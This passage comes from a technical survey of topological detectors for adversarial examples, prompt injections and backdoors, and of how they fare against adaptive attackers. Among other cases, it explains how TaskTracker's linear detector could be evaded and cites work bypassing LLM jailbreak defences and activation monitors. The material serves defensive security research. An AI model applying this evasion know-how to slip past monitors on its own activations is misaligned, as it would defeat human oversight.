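When half the inputs are poisoned, as in the experiment, this is 0.25Δ². If only 1% are poisoned, it is about 0.01Δ², and ordinary variation between clean inputs would probably determine which layers stand out.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) obtains a diagram from a single input in another way. It represents each attention head in the last 15 layers as a point whose coordinates are the head's flattened attention map. A model with 32 heads per layer would give 480 points for each response. The method was not designed to detect attacks, but a detector could build diagrams the same way without waiting for a batch of inputs.

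Simpler measurements of the same activations are an important comparison for any detector that uses persistent homology. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) examined hidden states and attention outputs in eight models and found patterns that distinguish jailbreaks from benign prompts. One of its measurements, the magnitude of the hidden states in each layer, would be a simple baseline.

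## Tests against attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates so far were measured on attacks that aimed only to fool the model. An attacker who knows about the detector also tries to keep the measured shape looking normal. Since 2017, researchers have tested many other detectors against such attackers, and they have usually failed. Detectors based on persistent homology have rarely been tested this way, and even the closest tests are hard to interpret.

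### What a sound test requires

Anyone who tests a detector has to state what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows which method the defender uses but does not have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its settings.

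A topological detector can depend on information that the trained network doesn't contain. In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert and colleagues select edges by comparing each trained weight with its value before training, so an attacker who steals only the trained network can't reproduce the selection exactly. Evaluators may treat the initial weights as secret, but they should also measure what happens if the weights leak. If the detector tests batches of inputs, the attacker's relevant knowledge includes the clean reference images, and evaluators should state how much of the batch the attacker controls.

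The attack must fool the model and pass the detector with the same input. Let f(x') be the model's answer, y the correct one, s(x') the detector's score and τ the threshold above which it flags an input. The attacker's success rate is the share of test inputs for which the attack finds an x' within the budget such that

f(x') ≠ y and s(x') ≤ τ

The tester sets the threshold τ on clean data before the attack, for example at a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose an ordinary attack fools the model on every image, but the detector catches 95% of them, so 5% get through. An adaptive attack might fool the model on only 80% of images, but if the detector catches a quarter of those, 60% of all images get through. The adaptive attack is far more dangerous, although it looks weaker if one measures only the model's errors. AUC is also a poor substitute for the percentage of images that get through, because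 it averages over thresholds that no operator would use.

A gradient attack can fail because no adversarial input exists within the perturbation budget, or because the gradient gives the attack no useful direction. The persistent-edge count in Gebhart and Schrater's detector, for example, is always a whole number, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack on this count could fail even if a successful adversarial image were nearby.

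Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list several signs of this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A single-step attack may beat one with many steps, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one. Another sign is a success rate that doesn't rise with the budget, or doesn't reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. With no limit, the attacker could replace a cat photograph with a clean dog photograph that the detector accepts, so an attack that still fails must be faulty.

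Testers should also try gradient-free attacks that query the model and the detector together. One successful attack proves a weakness, but the detector may still be vulnerable if every attack fails, because the tester may not have found the right one.

### How earlier detectors fared

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including an early batch test based on maximum mean discrepancy, and defeated all of them with attack objectives designed to evade them. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images were not intrinsic. This matters for topological detectors because they also assume that adversarial inputs differ measurably from clean ones.

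Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on gradients that misled attackers, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The defences included local intrinsic dimensionality, one of Goibert and colleagues' two established baselines. It failed even against attackers who did not adapt to it, because it missed adversarial images that the model misclassified with high confidence. On CIFAR-10, the defended system's accuracy fell to 5% when attackers could change each pixel value by at most 0.031 (about 8/255).

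By 2020, many designers were running adaptive tests on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 published defences whose designers had attempted such tests, and circumvented all 13. A designer's own adaptive test is therefore only weak evidence of robustness, since the designer may not have tried a strong enough attack.

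The Mahalanobis detector, the other baseline, owed part of its reputation to original trials that used larger attacks than stated. Goibert and colleagues found that the original code used the stated PGD budget as the size of each step, not as a limit on the total change. With 50 steps, a stated budget of 0.01 could allow a change of up to 0.5, half the brightness range. Perturbations that large are much easier to detect, which helps to explain the detector's lower scores in Goibert and colleagues' own comparison, where the budget limited the total change. That comparison was not an adaptive test, so it does not measure how much further the scores would fall against an attacker who knows the detector.

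Outperforming these two baselines, as Goibert and colleagues' topological detector mostly did, is therefore weak evidence of security.

Defences for language models also often fail against attackers who know how they work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the majority had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. None of the 12 used persistent homology. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed that attackers can also evade monitors that read a language model's activations.

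### What the topological studies tested

The table covers the main topological detectors, along with one system that cleans images instead of flagging them.

| Study | What the attacker knew | Was the defence in the attack's objective? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebhart and Schrater, 2017 | The network | No | Best rule missed 10 of 450 low-confidence attacks and none of 450 high-confidence ones |
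| Goibert and colleagues | The network, its labels, or only a similar network | No | Best AUC on three of four datasets, similar to the baselines on the fourth |
| Vu and colleagues | The image-text model | Not in the six standard attacks | Nearly 100% power against many attacks on CIFAR-10 |
| Fay and colleagues, TaskTracker data | Not the barcode classifier | No | 100% accuracy on batches |
| Fay and colleagues, competition data | Other prompt-injection defences | Only the other defences | Barcode statistics still differed from clean ones |
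| Liu | The network and the detector, for BPDA | Yes, for BPDA | Original detector flagged 0%, revised one 100% |
| Kumar and colleagues | The classifier and the cleaner, for BPDA | Yes, for BPDA | Attack succeeded in 81% of cases on MNIST and 84% on EMNIST |

Liu ran the most direct test of a detector that uses persistent homology, but the result is ambiguous. The original detector also missed every ordinary PGD attack, so it may have failed against BPDA for reasons unrelated to the attack being adapted to it. Liu gives a single set of BPDA results for both versions, so the revised detector seems to have been tested against an attack built for the original. A proper test would have required a new attack built for the revised version.

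The result from Kumar and colleagues is clearer, but their system uses persistent homology only during training. The attack defeated a pair of ordinary neural networks, so the result does not show how easily an attacker could manipulate a persistence diagram.

The topological losses of Vu and colleagues would help with a stronger test, because an attacker could use the gradients of these losses to learn which changes to an image make the batch look less suspicious. However, the attacker may not have the other images in the batch or the held-out clean set.

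### The claim that no white-box attack would work

In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater cite Carlini and Wagner's review and note that an attacker can fool additional detectors by altering the attack's loss function. But they write that they "cannot envision a white-box attack" that would significantly change the performance of their own methods. Their reason is the methods' "deep integration with the features present in the input space". They also argue that the methods use computations from the whole network, while attacks act on its output scores.

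An attacker can still target a detector that uses the whole network, because the edge weights depend on the pixels and the attacker can compute gradients for them. Edge counting reduces the entire graph to one number, so it adds only one condition for the attacker to meet. A detector that checked thousands of edges separately would add thousands of conditions, which might be impossible to meet within a small perturbation budget.

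Two points in the same paper also weaken the claim. When Gebhart and Schrater moved gradually from one image to another, the Wasserstein distance between the persistence diagrams changed almost continuously, so an attacker who takes small steps would get useful feedback from the diagram. Gebhart and Schrater also suggest that the extra long-lived components in adversarial images may be an artefact of the optimisation that produced those images. If so, a different optimisation might not create them.

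Their own results allow a rough estimate of how often an attacker could evade edge counting without changing the attack. Each of the 50 original images had nine adversarial versions, so the 10 low-confidence attacks that edge counting missed came from between two and ten originals. An attacker who does not care which wrong digit the network outputs, and who can try each version on a copy of the detector before sending it, would therefore succeed on 4% to 20% of the originals.

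None of this proves that a full adaptive attack would succeed within a small perturbation budget, since MNIST digits are simple and hiding the trace might require visible changes. But the detector's deep integration with the network is not a reason to expect the attack to fail.

### Why the Boundary attack is not an adaptive test

Goibert and colleagues write that their results on the Boundary attack show their detector does not rely on gradient masking, the misleading gradients described above. Because the Boundary attack uses no gradients, this may look like one of the checks a sound test needs.

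The attack queried only the classifier, and the detector scored each image after the attack had finished, so the detector's scores did not affect the search. To check the detector for gradient masking, the attack would have to accept a step only if the classifier mislabeled the image and the detector did not flag it. The tester could then compare this attack's success rate with that of a gradient attack on the classifier and detector together.

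The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that the detectable trace is not limited to attacks that follow gradients, since images from the Boundary attack also left one on the four main datasets. Goibert and colleagues' transferred attacks are further from an adaptive test, because the attackers made them on separate networks and had no access to the original network or its detector.

Goibert and colleagues make a related assumption in an appendix illustration. It shows points scattered around a circle, where random noise hardly changes the persistence diagram but one badly placed point adds an obvious feature. They take this to mean that diagrams are stable under random noise but not under adversarial noise. The stability theorem does not distinguish between the two. The extra feature appears because of where the new point lies, and an attacker who knew about the diagram would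 have good reason to put the point somewhere else.

### Prompt injections written to evade other defences

Fay and colleagues' appendix includes attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft dataset from a public competition. Participants wrote prompt injections to get past four defences, including TaskTracker, used separately and together. Fay and colleagues found that the barcode statistics for these attacks in layer 16 of Mistral 7B were clearly different from those for clean inputs. They call this a particularly strong test of whether the features reflect a fundamental shift or an artefact that attackers could easily subvert.

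The competition's attacks provide a stronger test than the TaskTracker data alone, because people adapted them to real defences. But the competition did not reward anyone for changing a barcode, and an attack that evades TaskTracker could easily leave the barcode unchanged.

TaskTracker's linear detector computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, so it measures position along a single direction. The barcode depends instead on the distances between activations. An attacker can therefore bring the linear score down to a normal level by moving every activation the same amount in the detector's direction, which changes none of the distances between attacked activations. Even if the attacker removed all the variation in that direction, each distance would shrink by only about 0.01%, assuming that 4,096 directions contribute equally to the squared distances.

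Actual prompt injections change many coordinates at once, so the competition entries were not as simple as this example. But the example shows that the barcode could still detect attacks designed to fool TaskTracker even if it is easy to fool directly. A direct test would reward participants for making a collection of attacks produce the same barcode statistics as clean messages. This may be difficult for people who each control only one message, and much easier for someone who supplies most of the batch.

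### An attack that optimises persistent homology

*Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) uses persistent homology to attack classifiers that identify three-dimensional objects, such as aeroplanes and chairs, from clouds of points produced by a scanner or design program. The attack moves the points slightly so that the classifier names the wrong object. It computes components, loops and cavities from an alpha complex, which is similar to a Vietoris-Rips complex but needs less computation in three dimensions.

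The attack minimises

L = 10 · L_cls + 0.001 · L_PH + 5 · L_geom

where L_cls rewards a wrong classification, L_PH changes the topology and L_geom keeps the surface looking natural. The topological term includes the lifetimes of the 50 most persistent features in each dimension. The attack starts by shortening these lifetimes and later switches to lengthening them.

On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 classes, the attack fooled the PointNet classifier 99.86% of the time and the DGCNN classifier 100%. It also fooled both classifiers 100% of the time on two other datasets, one of which contains scans of real objects. Several older attacks without a topological term also achieved 100% on ModelNet40, so the success rate alone does not show that topology is useful.

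Nampoothiry and colleagues also removed parts of the objective and attacked PointNet on ModelNet40 again.

| Terms in the objective | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Classification only | 99.19% |
| Classification and topology | 99.09% |
| Classification, topology and geometry | 99.86% |

Adding the topological term to the classification term did not raise the success rate. If the comparison used all 2,468 test objects, the first two rows differ by two or three objects. The full objective did slightly better, but the table has no row for the classification and geometric terms alone, so the gain may have come from the geometric term. These results do not support the hypothesis that the classifier fails because the topology changed.

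The formula for the topological term also conflicts with its description. One part of the term is the squared distance between a learned summary of the clean diagram and the same summary of the adversarial one. Nampoothiry and colleagues write that this part pushes the two apart. But the attack minimises a total that includes the term with a positive sign, so the printed formula would pull the summaries together. If the code follows that formula, this part of the attack already does what an attacker trying to evade a topological detector would want.

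The finished attacks did change the topology, mostly in the cavities. On average, persistent entropy rose by about 0.06 for components, fell by 0.03 for loops and fell by 1.49 for cavities. The detectors in the table above mostly use components and loops, so judging by entropy alone, they might have detected little of this change. A detector that measured cavities might have caught the attack easily. Nampoothiry and colleagues did not test a detector. They also count any difference in entropy as a change in topology, so it is unclear how these shifts compare with ordinary variation between objects.

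The most useful finding for detection is that the method is practical, taking about 8 seconds on average to produce one adversarial object on a laptop with a consumer graphics card. Persistent homology is therefore fast enough to include in an attack on small three-dimensional clouds, and its gradients work well enough to use in the optimisation. The result does not transfer directly to a cloud of 4,096 language-model activations, each with thousands of coordinates. This attacker also wanted to alter the shape, whereas an attacker facing a topological detector would want to preserve it.

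### A detector based on changing neighbours

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) is a detector for backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, makes the trained network output a class the attacker chose. TED examines how an input's neighbours change from layer to layer. "Topological" here refers broadly to which inputs are near each other, and TED does not compute persistent homology.

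At each layer l, the method sorts a set of clean inputs by their distance from the new input x. It then records K_l(x), the rank of the nearest one that belongs to the class the network predicts for x. The ranks for all N layers form a list:

TED(x) = [K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x)]

Suppose a network with four layers classifies two images as stop signs. A real stop sign might have ranks 3, 1, 1 and 1, because it is close to other stop signs from the first layer. A speed-limit sign with a trigger might have ranks 40, 35, 12 and 1, because it is close to stop signs only in the last layer. TED learns which lists of ranks are usual for clean inputs and flags inputs with unusual lists.

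*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested TED against two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. Both poison the training data in ways that weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, so that triggered images look less unusual inside the network. The paper also introduced a repaired detector, called TED-LaST. Each test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images. The paper reported precision and F1 scores, and the rates in the table are calculated from those scores. GTSRB is a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes.

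| Dataset and attack | Caught by TED | TED's false-positive rate | Caught by TED-LaST | TED-LaST's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 57% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 70% | 7% | 91% | 5% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Blend | 96% | 5% | 97% | 4% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 45% | 4% | about 100% | 4% |

TED caught about 91% of simple backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. The adaptive attacks weakened it considerably in three of the four settings but did not defeat it. In the fourth, Adap-Blend on GTSRB, TED withstood the attack almost perfectly. Mo and colleagues write that these attacks circumvent TED, but their results don't support so strong a claim.

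The repaired detector, TED-LaST, compares an input only with clean inputs of the predicted class, because a list of ranks that is normal for one class may be suspicious for another. It also gives more weight to layers in which that class forms a distinct group. The method needs a small set of clean, correctly labeled images, and Mo and colleagues used 200 per class.

Both detectors were also tested against harder attacks, in which one trigger leads to different target classes. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the repaired detector, TED-LaST, caught about 80% of the poisoned images, while the original TED caught about 44%.

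The attacks in these experiments are "adaptive" only in a limited sense. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch date from 2022, two years before TED, and were designed to defeat detectors that rely on a clear separation between clean and poisoned inputs. The harder attacks train the network on clean images, poisoned images and images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Their training objective does not include either detector's score. An attacker who optimised against TED-LaST might do considerably better.

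The results apply to persistent homology only by analogy. These attackers altered the training data, so they had far more power than someone who only submits an image or a document. TED also uses ranks, which behave differently from the birth and death scales in a persistence diagram. But TED, like most topological detectors, assumes that an attacked input takes an unusual path through the network, and these attackers made that path look more normal without targeting the detector.

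### Running costs and use in practice

There appears to be no public record of a working service that relies on a topological detector. The published computing requirements help explain why, though only a few studies give measured running times.

Gebhart and Schrater say the main drawback of their method is the amount of computation it needs, though they give no running times. The detector has to compute persistent homology for every image, and the largest layer of their small network had about 257,000 edges even after they discarded 99% of them. Their matching rules also compare each image with every class, which they thought might become intractable with thousands of classes.

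Goibert and colleagues reduce computation time by fixing a small set of edges in advance. In their test on CIFAR-10, the time grew roughly in proportion to the share of edges they kept, and small shares gave almost the same AUC as larger ones. An operator could therefore avoid much of the computation with little loss of accuracy against ordinary attacks. The test did not measure whether a smaller graph would be easier to evade.

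For batch tests on language models, the wait to fill a batch is a bigger obstacle than the computation. Fay and colleagues' 37 seconds per diagram is only 9 milliseconds per prompt in a batch of 4,096. A service with a million prompts a day would fill about 244 such batches, and one data-centre processor could analyse one layer for all of them in about two and a half hours. But each batch would take almost six minutes to fill, so the service would have answered most of the prompts before the test began. Such a test could alert an operator to an attack already under way, but it couldn't stop the first malicious prompt.

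TED-LaST avoids most of this computation because it only compares distances. With 200 reference images for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and about 20 layers, it needs roughly 40,000 distances per input, which a modern processor can compute quickly. Anyone adding persistent homology to such a detector would have to show that it catches enough additional attacks to justify the extra time.
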